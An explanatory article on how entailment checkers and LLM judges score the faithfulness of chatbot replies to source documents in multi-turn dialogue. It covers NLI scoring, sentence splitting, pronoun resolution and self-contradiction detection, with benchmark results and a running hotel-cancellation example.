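# LLM judges and entailment checkers for scoring faithfulness in multi-turn dialogue

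## What do the two kinds of metric measure?

Many chatbots answer questions from documents. The software finds a passage relevant to the user's message, and a large language model (LLM) writes a reply that should be based on it. The reply may still contain statements that the passage does not support, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Checking replies by hand is slow and expensive for a chatbot with many users, so developers also use automatic metrics, which are programs that take a reply and its evidence and return a label or a score. Two common kinds are the entailment checker, a usually fairly small classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, and the LLM judge, an LLM instructed to assess a reply. Both are easiest to understand on a single question and answer, because in a conversation the meaning of a message, and sometimes the evidence for it, depends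 on earlier messages.

Suppose a hotel's cancellation policy reads, "Cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival. After that, one night is charged." A user asks the hotel's chatbot whether cancelling is free, and the chatbot correctly answers that it is, up to 48 hours before arrival. The user then asks, "And the day before?" The chatbot replies, "No, sorry, you'd pay for one night then." The policy is the source, and each message is a turn. A metric scores the last reply, and the messages before it are the dialogue history.

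### Faithfulness, factuality and self-contradiction

A reply is faithful when the evidence given to the assistant supports every factual claim in it. Factuality means that the claims are true, whether or not the evidence mentions them. If the hotel dropped the charge last week and nobody updated the document, the hotel reply would be false but still faithful. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 12 metrics on 11 datasets, uses this strict definition of faithfulness, under which only the grounding text counts as evidence. It also excludes opinions and chit-chat from the assessment, so the word "sorry" needs no support.

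The opposite case is a true statement that the evidence lacks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give both criteria a formal definition for single questions with short reference answers. Write R for the reference and c for a claim in the answer, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives enough evidence for c. The answer then counts as a hallucination

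- under faithfulness, if for some claim c, R ⊭ c;
- under factual correctness, if for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) and is untrue.

A source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, and the two criteria differ only on such claims. Suppose the hotel assistant had replied that cancelling the day before is free. Both criteria would flag this because the policy contradicts it. Both would also flag an invented refund period added to the correct answer. But if the assistant had added, truthfully, that the hotel takes the charge from the card on file, only the faithfulness criterion would flag it, because the policy doesn't mention cards.

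Researchers differ a good deal in how they use these words. Honovich and colleagues use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, and others use "attribution" for much the same property. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also counts conflict with the user's instructions or with the model's own earlier text as unfaithfulness.

That last kind of conflict, in which a turn conflicts with something the same speaker said before, is called self-contradiction. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treat clear logical clashes as contradictions, such as having a dog and not having one, along with pairs that the same person would be unlikely to utter, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor". They assume that two sentences are always enough to show the conflict, which makes the problem easy to give to a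 classifier but leaves out contradictions spread over three or more sentences.

Self-contradiction and unfaithfulness can occur separately. If the hotel assistant had first told the user that cancelling is always free, its last reply would contradict that mistake but be faithful to the policy. If it had repeated the mistake instead, it would have been consistent but unfaithful.

### The source and the dialogue history

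A conversational turn therefore has to be checked using both the source passage and the dialogue history, and the role of the history is harder to define. Often it only settles what the reply means. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968, and then asks how old he was at the time. The system answers that he was 25. Nobody can check "he was 25 years old" against an encyclopedia without knowing who "he" is and which date is meant. The history lets a reader expand the reply into a full statement, that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The test is then whether an ordinary reader would accept "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the full statement.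 In this example, P gives his birth date and the album's release date, so the reader can calculate his age.

Decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense on its own. In the hotel example, the rewritten sentence is roughly "A guest who cancels the day before arrival pays for one night". The dialogue history is needed to fill in the topic of cancelling and the day, but all the support for the statement comes from the policy.

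The dialogue history can also be evidence. If the user had mentioned booking two rooms, a reply that gave the total for both would rest partly on the policy and partly on the user's own words. Researchers disagree about whether to allow this. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines an utterance as faithful if some non-empty subset of the knowledge sentences supplied for that turn logically implies it. The definition mentions the history but does not count it as evidence, so a reply that correctly repeated the user's booking dates would be unfaithful. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), which checks a conversation turn by turn, allows a new claim to rest on either the current passage or a running store of claims from the assistant's earlier turns. The store includes opinions as well as claims that passed the check, since later turns can contradict either. It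 excludes claims that the evidence contradicted or failed to support, because an early mistake could otherwise be used to support its own repetition.

### What an entailment checker computes

Textual entailment is looser than logical implication. A text entails a hypothesis if a typical person who read the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. An ordinary reader of the hotel policy would conclude that a guest who cancels the day before pays for one night, even though the policy never mentions "the day before" and a logical proof would need an extra premise about the number of hours in a day. The relation runs in one direction, so a reader could not infer the policy's 48-hour limit from that conclusion.

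Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of sorting pairs of texts by this relation. The first text is the premise and the second the hypothesis, and the label is entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the premise does not settle the question either way. The instructions on Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* page show a typical checker at work (Hugging Face is a site where developers share models). Its developer trained it on 392,702 premise–hypothesis pairs, and its accuracy on the matching test set is 0.90. The network takes the two texts as one input and returns three raw numbers, one per label: z_E, z_N and z_C. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

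P(entailment) = exp(z_E) / [exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C)]

and likewise for the other two labels. To make a faithfulness metric out of this, Honovich and colleagues enter the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, and use P(entailment) as the score. Their own checker is a large one for its kind, with 11 billion parameters. A developer who wants a yes or a no also has to choose a threshold, commonly 0.5, and flag the replies that fall below it.

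This score doesn't show how the remaining probability is split between neutral and contradiction. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reply gets 0.30 for entailment, 0.60 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction, while another gets 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. Both score 0.30, although by the checker's own output the first is probably unsupported and the second is probably contradicted. And since entailment is always relative to the premise, no threshold can separate unsupported claims that are true from those that are false. The checker tests faithfulness, so a user who wants to measure factuality needs a different method.

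### What an LLM judge is asked to do

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the LLM judge its name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They studied which chatbot's answers people prefer, a broader question than faithfulness. Their judge can compare two answers, choosing the better one or declaring a tie, or it can score a single answer. Either prompt may include a reference solution. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots, so comparing them all can take many judgments. Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model.

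The simplest way for a judge to score faithfulness is to label each reply as supported or unsupported. It can instead rate the reply on a scale, such as 1 to 5. A judge can also compare whole conversations. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations about the same document and plants one flaw in one turn of one of them. The flaw may be a self-contradiction or an invented answer, but also a badly organised explanation or a needless refusal, so the task covers more than faithfulness. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, which guards against judges that pick the right conversation for the wrong reason. A judge can also give a verdict on each claim, as in Lewis and colleagues, after an earlier step has split the turn into single factual statements.

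For the last hotel reply, the inputs and outputs are as follows.

| Metric | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment checker | Premise: the two sentences of the policy. Hypothesis: "No, sorry, you'd pay for one night then." | Three probabilities, of which P(entailment) is the score |
| Judge, verdict per reply | Instructions, the policy, the dialogue history and the reply | Supported or unsupported |
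| Judge, rating | The same, with a scale and a description of its levels | A number |
| Judge, choice between conversations | Instructions, the policy, this conversation and a rival one, for instance one where the assistant answers that the day before is free too | The better conversation, possibly with the faulty turn and the type of fault |
| Judge, verdict per claim | Instructions, the policy, claims accepted from earlier turns, and the claim "Cancelling the day before arrival costs one night" | A verdict on that claim |

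In its basic form, an entailment checker doesn't receive the dialogue history. A developer can take the extra step of adding the history to the premise or rewriting the hypothesis beforehand, but an LLM judge's prompt already has room for the whole exchange.

*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, notes that a judge's labels, preferences and numerical scores measure different things. A judge may correctly prefer one hotel conversation to another when both contain unsupported claims, so the preference doesn't show whether either is faithful. The paper also treats the judge as the whole combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (how the model picks its words) and threshold. On that view, evidence that a judge works applies only to the combination tested, and a developer who rewrites the prompt needs to test the judge again.

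### Labelled dialogues and measures of agreement

Testing either metric requires replies that people have already labelled, and much of the work on dialogue goes back to *Wizard of Wikipedia*. For that collection, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers to chat about 1,365 topics, producing 22,311 dialogues of about nine turns each. One worker, the "wizard", could see Wikipedia passages and based each reply on at most one sentence from them, while the other, the "apprentice", played a curious learner. BEGIN, introduced by Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, contains some 12,000 replies by language models trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia* or one of two other dialogue datasets. Annotators saw the source snippet, the previous turn and the reply, and labelled the reply fully attributable, not attributable or generic (as in "I don't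 know about that"). The 836 BEGIN examples in *TRUE* come from an early version that had only *Wizard of Wikipedia* material. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had workers rewrite the wizard's replies wherever they went beyond the chosen snippet, and the workers edited 84.7% of them across 5,649 dialogues. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, against 20.9% of replies in the original collection, where the wizards evidently talked about themselves a lot. FaithDial covers every assistant turn in a dialogue, but in both datasets each label concerns a single reply and its own snippet, not the conversation as a whole.

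Several measures describe how well a metric matches such labels. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful replies that the metric flags. Specificity is the share of faithful replies that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged replies that are unfaithful. AUC is the chance that the metric ranks a random unfaithful reply as more suspect than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold, and some papers multiply it by 100. Chance-corrected agreement discounts the matches that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters.

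These measures can give very different impressions of the same metric. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 300 single-turn answers by one model for factual correctness, and the labellers marked 153 as hallucinated. GPT-5.4, prompted with a faithfulness-style criterion, flagged all 153, but also 144 of the 147 good answers. Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 2%. Its F1 was 0.68, which might look tolerable, but its kappa was 0.02, barely better than chance. When the prompt asked for factual correctness instead, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinated ones. F1 rose to 0.83 and kappa to 0.62. For comparison, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on a mixed sample from the same study.

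Much of the gap in the first result came from true details that the short reference answers did not contain. When the researchers removed these details from answers, the share of good answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness-style prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A judge that flags such details is roughly following a faithfulness prompt, but the human labels were for a different property, so the gap should not be read as simple incompetence.

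## Why can an entailment checker work on a single question and answer?

An entailment checker takes two texts, but answering a question from a document involves three: the question, the answer and the source. In the hotel example, suppose the user first asks, "Is cancelling free?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, up to 48 hours before arrival." The reply can't be judged true or false on its own, so the developer merges it with the question to form the hypothesis, "Cancelling is free up to 48 hours before arrival." The two sentences of the policy are the premise. The checker might return probabilities of 0.97 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction, in which case the reply passes at a threshold of 0.5. If the chatbot had said 24 hours, the merged statement would conflict with the policy, and the checker should assign most of the probability to contradiction.

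After the merging, the pair closely resembles the checker's training data. NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, and the policy is only two sentences long. The hypothesis is also a complete statement, as hypotheses usually are in training. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024), a study of why a model's answers vary, uses a standard checker for answers to questions but an LLM for sentence fragments, because fragments are unlike NLI training data.

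The reply also contains only factual content, which helps the checker. A checker tests the whole hypothesis against the premise, so a personal remark like "I've never heard of stamps" can make it reject a reply whose factual part is correct. In *TRUE*'s analysis of difficult cases, such remarks caused errors in 10 of 62 dialogue replies.

### Turning questions and answers into statements

Researchers proposed checking answers by entailment as early as 2006, but an attempt in 2013 worked poorly, possibly because entailment systems were still weak. Chen, Choi and Durrett returned to the idea with stronger models in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (2021). In their system, a question-answering model picks an answer from a passage, and a language model with 3 billion parameters merges the question and answer into a statement. Another model of the same size rewrites the passage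 sentence that contains the answer so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". The checker then tests whether the rewritten sentence entails the statement, without using the rest of the passage.

The researchers first tried a checker trained only on MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset. They tested it on SQuAD 2.0, which pairs Wikipedia passages with questions, including some that the passage cannot answer. The checker rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to answerable ones. These are good results for a checker with no training on question answering, but it still accepted more than a fifth of the unsupported answers. One unanswerable question asked which naval base fell to the Normans. The passage says that Dyrrachium, an important naval base, fell to the Byzantines. The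 question-answering model answered Dyrrachium anyway, and the checker correctly rejected it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the checker could help a system decide which questions to answer. On five datasets, they let the system answer only the 20% of questions where it was most confident. When they selected questions by the question-answering model's own confidence, F1 (the word overlap between the answer and the reference) was 81.6. A weighted combination of that confidence and the checker's P(entailment) raised it to 87.1. This checker was trained on both MNLI and pairs made from a question-answering dataset. Checkers trained only on NLI data did poorly when used without the question-answering model's confidence.

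Question conversion and decontextualisation both improved the MNLI checker's average results, although on two datasets the full passage worked better than the rewritten sentence. The two steps caused only 18 of the 300 errors that the researchers examined by hand, 100 from each of three datasets. But conversion can hide a bad answer. When asked how old the US vice president was, the question-answering model answered "Mike Pence". The converter turned this into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true at one time but does not give his age.

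Many of the other "errors" were arguably correct decisions. Asked who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, the model correctly answered Ted Danson. But the sentence it relied on says only that Danson's character, Michael, introduces the heroine to a heaven-like place he designed. The checker rejected the answer because the sentence doesn't say that Michael is the villain. Cases like this made up 23 of the 100 errors on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions, and 42 of the 100 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The benchmark counts these rejections as errors because it scores whether the answer is right, but a developer testing for faithfulness would want the checker to make them.

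### Comparing two answers

Entailment can also show whether two short answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, needed such a test for semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer. They sample several answers to one question, group the answers that share a meaning, and compute

SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

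where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counted as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. With the two Paris answers in one group, the entropy falls to 0.33, a better reflection of how sure the model is.

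Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction isn't enough. For example, "Free until 48 hours before arrival, then one night" entails "Free until 48 hours before arrival", but the reverse fails because the shorter answer leaves out the charge. The question again has to supply context, since "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer instead of rewriting the two as a statement. They labelled 300 generated outputs by hand, and the checker's decisions about shared meaning were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages.

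Semantic entropy doesn't measure faithfulness, because the calculation doesn't compare the answers with a source. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will appear certain. But researchers have used it several times to test what changes when an LLM replaces a small entailment checker.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried both an entailment checker and an LLM. They chose the LLM, GPT-3.5, prompted to label pairs of answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral, because its labels agreed well with human raters. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings. The gap shows the value of grouping answers by meaning, but not how much the LLM contributed.

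*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) comes closer to isolating the LLM's contribution. It uses semantic entropy to train models to decline questions they would get wrong, then measures the trained model's distance from one that answers everything correctly. With sentence-length answers, replacing the small checker with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reduced this distance from 0.411 to 0.364. With answers of a few words, it made almost no difference (0.427 and 0.428).

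A direct comparison with human groupings also favours the small checker on short answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used 131 questions, each with several possible short answers, and had one annotator sort the generated answers by meaning. Where the answers differed in meaning, the small checker agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84%. Where all the answers meant the same, the figures were 89% and 80%. This is a small test with a modest LLM, but it fits the idea that a checker does best on texts like its training data. *SENECA* (2026) and *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) still group answers with versions of DeBERTa, the family of small models that included the original checker.

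Entailment is still a strict test when an LLM does the checking. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticizes this all-or-nothing treatment and proposes a graded measure of similarity instead. But such a measure may rate "free until 48 hours before" and "free until 24 hours before" as nearly the same, even though they have different consequences for the guest.

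Entailment checkers can also compare a model's answer with a reference answer. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) tested this on 3,000 answers that people had labeled as matching the reference or not. An off-the-shelf checker agreed with the human labels on 83.6% of them, the same as GPT-4o used as a judge. Adding a simple test for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer raised the checker's accuracy to 84.5%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the researchers made it reply with a single digit and no reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about stronger judges.

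The result also doesn't carry over directly to faithfulness, because the test runs in the other direction. Here, the generated answer is the premise and the reference is the hypothesis. If the hotel chatbot gave the correct deadline and then invented a refund period, its answer would still entail the reference and should pass. To test faithfulness, the source has to be the premise and the answer the hypothesis, so that the checker also tests the invented detail.

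### Longer sources

A source can be much longer than the hotel's policy, and early attempts to use whole documents as premises went badly. In one of them, an off-the-shelf checker correctly sorted summaries into consistent and inconsistent only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to the mismatch between whole documents and sentence-level training data. Their method runs the checker on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages these:

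score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij

Here N is the number of summary sentences, and E_ij is P(entailment) with source sentence i as the premise and summary sentence j as the hypothesis. The same calculation works for a chatbot's reply. In the paper's example, the highest scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The document doesn't support the last sentence, yet the checker gave the summary 0.91 when it compared the whole document with the whole summary.

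An average of 0.67 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so the error would go undetected. Using the lowest sentence score instead would catch it but would also reject more good texts. Laban and colleagues add a small trained layer that uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. They tested the method with and without this layer on six collections of summaries, using balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. It scored 74.4% with the layer and 72.1% without it, compared with 61.3% for a checker that processed each document as a whole.

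Splitting explains only part of this improvement. With a checker trained on MNLI alone, splitting both texts into sentences raised the simple version's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. But when the training data also included VitaminC, a dataset of claims based on factual edits to Wikipedia, the simple version scored 72.1% with or without splitting, and 73.1% when only the summary was split. Splitting the source may therefore help little if the checker is trained on more suitable data.

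*TRUE* then tested these methods on a wider range of texts. Five of its 11 datasets contain summaries, three contain dialogue replies, two contain claims to verify and one contains paraphrases. The researchers converted all the human labels to yes or no, according to whether the source supports the whole text. *TRUE* reports AUC over individual examples to show how well a metric judges individual texts. Earlier evaluations couldn't show this because they had mainly measured how well a metric's scores for whole systems correlated with human ratings.

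The strongest methods included the 11-billion-parameter checker applied to whole texts, the simple version of SummaC, and Q², which generates questions from the reply, answers them from the source, and uses an NLI model to compare those answers with the reply's. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100. The average leaves out the two claim datasets because SummaC's checker had been trained on related data. All the dialogue results are for single replies.

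| Metric | Average of nine datasets | BEGIN (dialogue) | Q² replies (dialogue) | DialFact (dialogue) | PAWS (paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text checker | 81.5 | 82.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 86.4 |
| SummaC, simple version | 81.4 | 82.0 | 77.4 | 84.1 | 88.2 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 89.7 |
| Word overlap | 63.8 | 86.4 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 51.1 |

The next-best method averaged 72.2, and averaging the scores of the top three gave 86.0. A smaller version of the whole-text checker did worse, averaging 76.8. Developers have since used both benchmarks for training. Vectara's HHEM, a checker with 184 million parameters, was trained partly on the SummaC and *TRUE* data, so a high score on either would no longer be an independent test of it.

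### Limits that remain without a conversation

HHEM accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the premise and hypothesis together. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) point out in *On A Scale From 1 to 5* that the software by default cuts an overlong input from the end. The hypothesis comes last, so it is cut first, and the checker can return a confident score without having processed the claim. They instead divide the source into overlapping windows, test the full hypothesis against each, and keep the highest score. Checkers that accept longer inputs avoid this truncation but may still lose accuracy. In *TRUE*, all three leading methods did worse once the source exceeded 200 tokens, although the whole-text checker still had an AUC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens.

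Dividing the source into sentences causes problems when the support for a claim is spread over several of them. Suppose a guest asks a hotel, in a single complete question, what it costs to cancel the day before arrival. The answer is one night, but the policy's second sentence reads "After that, one night is charged", and "that" is unclear without the first sentence. Neither sentence alone supports the answer, so the higher of the two scores may be low even though the reply is faithful. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with single-sentence premises. In 31 of the 300 errors they examined, the checker rejected a correct answer because essential information was elsewhere in the passage. Larger pieces reduce this problem but make the premise less like the sentence pairs in most NLI training data.

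A checker may also have learned shortcuts from those pairs. For example, if entailed hypotheses in the training data tend to repeat the premise's words, the checker can learn to treat repetition as support. The PAWS results suggest that the better checkers do more than match words. PAWS contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but often different meanings. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing the tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing drums, and the second swaps their roles. Word overlap scores 51.1 on PAWS, which is close to guessing, while the whole-text checker scores 86.4.

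On BEGIN, however, counting shared words beats all the leading methods. The supported replies in that dataset share far more words with their sources than the unsupported ones do, so a checker could score well by relying on word overlap. On the other two dialogue datasets, the whole-text checker beats word overlap by only about five to seven points.

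## What in a conversation makes an entailment checker fail?

In a conversation, a reply often mixes facts with small talk and leaves out words that the user can fill in from earlier turns. With a single question and answer, a developer can usually give an entailment checker a complete statement to test against a short source. If the developer also checks a conversational reply against the dialogue history, the relevant turn may be one of dozens, and the speaker may have later corrected it.

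### Talk that needs no support

*With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the source is "American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes or drop scones" and the chatbot replies, "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Human annotators labelled the reply faithful because the source supports the comparison. But the source contains nothing about the speaker's tastes, so under ordinary NLI rules the label should be neutral and P(entailment) should be low. A low score is therefore correct for NLI but disagrees with the annotators' label, because they were doing a different task.

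To find out how much this matters, Steen and colleagues used the word "I" as a rough sign of personal talk. They measured its correlation with human labels and with checkers' scores using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. On the 1,088 labelled replies from *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), the correlation with the human labels was −0.03, so replies containing "I" were faithful about as often as the others. The correlation was −0.40 with the scores of the 11-billion-parameter checker from *TRUE* and −0.32 with those of a much smaller checker. Both checkers therefore tended to score replies lower for personal talk that the annotators had ignored.

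Not all annotators ignore it, however. In one FaithDial conversation, a user asks whether the other speaker surfs, and the speaker originally replies that they love it. Dziri and colleagues count this as a partial hallucination because the speaker in their dataset is supposed to be a bot. In the rewritten reply, the speaker admits that a bot can't surf. By this standard, a checker that rejected the original reply would be right. An invented experience might therefore need support, though a phrase like "I think" surely doesn't, and developers have to decide which remarks do before they count such rejections as errors.

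One possible fix is to filter out replies that make no factual claim before running the checker. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes this the first of three tasks in a dataset of 22,245 replies to conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The other two are finding evidence in Wikipedia and testing the reply against it. In the paper's main example, a user mentions having family in Ireland and asks whether the other speaker has been there. The reply "I haven't been but want to!" contains nothing that one could check in an encyclopedia, so a system should filter it out.

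The best of their simple filters classified 82.8% of the test replies correctly. A rule that let every reply through would be right about 88% of the time, because only about 12% of the replies lack a factual claim. Even a perfect filter of this kind wouldn't help with the pancake reply, which contains both a personal remark and a fact.

### Pronouns and missing words

Another reply in the Ireland conversation is "I haven't. It is an island in the north Atlantic right?" The evidence states that Ireland is an island in the North Atlantic, and the correct label is "supported". The hypothesis never mentions Ireland, but the checker may still return a high P(entailment) because Ireland is the only thing in the premise that "it" could refer to.

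The same guess can also make a checker accept an unfaithful reply. Suppose a user asks the hotel's chatbot about cancelling the airport shuttle, and the chatbot replies, "It's free until 48 hours before arrival." The hotel's policy covers only rooms, so the reply is unfaithful. But if the checker receives only the policy and the reply, it will probably accept the reply because the two match almost word for word.

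People in conversation often omit words or use pronouns. In *RiSAWOZ* (2020), a large collection of Chinese conversations with task assistants, annotators found omitted words in 30.5% of user turns and references such as pronouns in 26.3%. These figures cover only users, and an assistant's replies may well be more complete.

Gupta and colleagues tested how accurately existing models label such replies as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, given the evidence that annotators had selected for each reply. The three labels are equally common in the test set, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. A model trained on formal claims about Wikipedia articles reached 57.6%, and one trained on similar claims rewritten in a casual style reached 63.5%. Gupta and colleagues then trained the second model further on artificial examples made from *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations, which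 raised its accuracy to 69.2%.

The first two scores are low partly because the researchers selected difficult test replies. About half of the replies are machine-generated, and the researchers kept those that were hardest for existing models to classify, including models trained on the same kinds of claims. But the gap remains on the replies that people wrote, where the model trained on formal claims scored 60.8% and the model with dialogue training scored 74.2%.

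It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from pronouns. Giving the best model the last two turns of the conversation along with the reply raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 69.2%, even though those turns should help show what "it" refers to. When the system had to find its own evidence, the extra turns lowered accuracy slightly, from 52.4% to 51.6%. Adding them to the search query helped much more, raising the share of relevant documents found from 60.8% to 75.0%. This makes sense because a search for "it" can't find the article on Ireland, but the pronoun is easy to resolve once somebody has picked out a sentence about Ireland. A benchmark that supplies the right evidence will therefore understate the difficulty pronouns cause.

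Gupta and colleagues also describe errors with other causes. One reply called the biathlon a cross-country ski race, although according to the evidence the sport combines skiing with rifle shooting. Some models accepted the reply because it shared many words with the evidence. Another reply correctly named a band that the musician Dave Grohl had played in, but added that it was not one of his best. Four of the six models labelled this reply refuted, apparently because of the word "not", which was part of an opinion that needed no support.

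The obvious fix for pronouns and omissions is to rewrite the turn so it makes sense on its own before checking it. *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting* (Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies this to detecting when a chatbot contradicts itself. Rewriting the chatbot's turns raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures detection across all thresholds, by 6.5 points. The accuracy of detecting a contradiction together with its evidence rose by 4.5 points.

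But a rewriter can also introduce errors. In an example from *Incomplete Utterance Rewriting with Editing Operation Guidance and Utterance Augmentation* (2025), a user first wants an expensive restaurant serving Welsh food and later asks for Korean food, and GPT-4 rewrites the later request as one for an expensive restaurant. Newer models can still pick the wrong antecedent. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow long conversations, reports that they often choose a recent, plausible mention over the correct one further back. After such a mistake, the checker scores a fluent, complete statement that nobody made, and the score doesn't show that the rewrite was wrong.

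### Evidence in one of many turns

A reply can be acceptable by itself but conflict with something the assistant said ten turns earlier. To detect this, the developer has to take the premise from the dialogue history. *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing so. Its dataset, DECODE, tests whether the last turn of a conversation contradicts an earlier one, so it measures self-contradiction, not faithfulness to a source.

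Let u_0 to u_{n−1} be the earlier turns and u_n the last one, and let f(premise, hypothesis) be the checker's probability of contradiction. The simpler method joins the whole history into one premise, with a marker before each turn to show who is speaking:

ŷ = f([u_0, u_1, …, u_{n−1}], u_n)

The other method takes the set S of earlier turns by the same speaker, pairs each of them with the last turn, and keeps the highest result:

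ŷ = max { f(u_i, u_n) : u_i ∈ S }

In both cases, the system reports a contradiction if ŷ is above 0.5. The second method also shows which earlier turn caused the alarm.

Crowdworkers made the data by continuing existing conversations between people so that the last turn contradicted something earlier. The main test set contains 4,216 conversations, half of them with a contradiction. A second test uses 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself. Two more tests use edited versions of the contradictory conversations from the main set. One inserts two unrelated turns between the conflicting ones, so the contradiction is still there. The other deletes the earlier turns that the last one contradicts, so no contradiction should remain. The table shows the accuracy of the same network, trained on DECODE, with each method.

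| Test | Correct answer | Whole history as one premise | One earlier turn at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Half contradictions | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| Human–bot | Half contradictions | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Added turns | Always a contradiction | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Removed contradiction | Never a contradiction | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-history method does better on the main test, but it also reports a contradiction in about 66% of the conversations from which the researchers had removed the contradicted turn. It can't have been comparing the two turns in those cases. Nie and colleagues conclude that the network had learned superficial patterns in the training conversations. Its 97.5% on the added-turns test is weak evidence of skill, because a system that always reported a contradiction would score 100% there. Pairing is more reliable on the chatbot conversations, which are the kind a developer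 would want to check.

These tests also contain far more contradictions than ordinary conversations do. When Nie and colleagues ran the pairing method on every chatbot turn in the human–bot conversations, only 381 of the 8,933 turns were contradictions. The method caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the turns it flagged were contradictions. It wrongly flagged roughly one in ten consistent turns.

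Taking the maximum score across earlier turns makes false alarms more likely as a conversation gets longer, because each earlier turn is another chance for one. Suppose the checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 3% of pairs. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, after ten earlier turns by the assistant, and 46% after twenty. Errors on real pairs are probably not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

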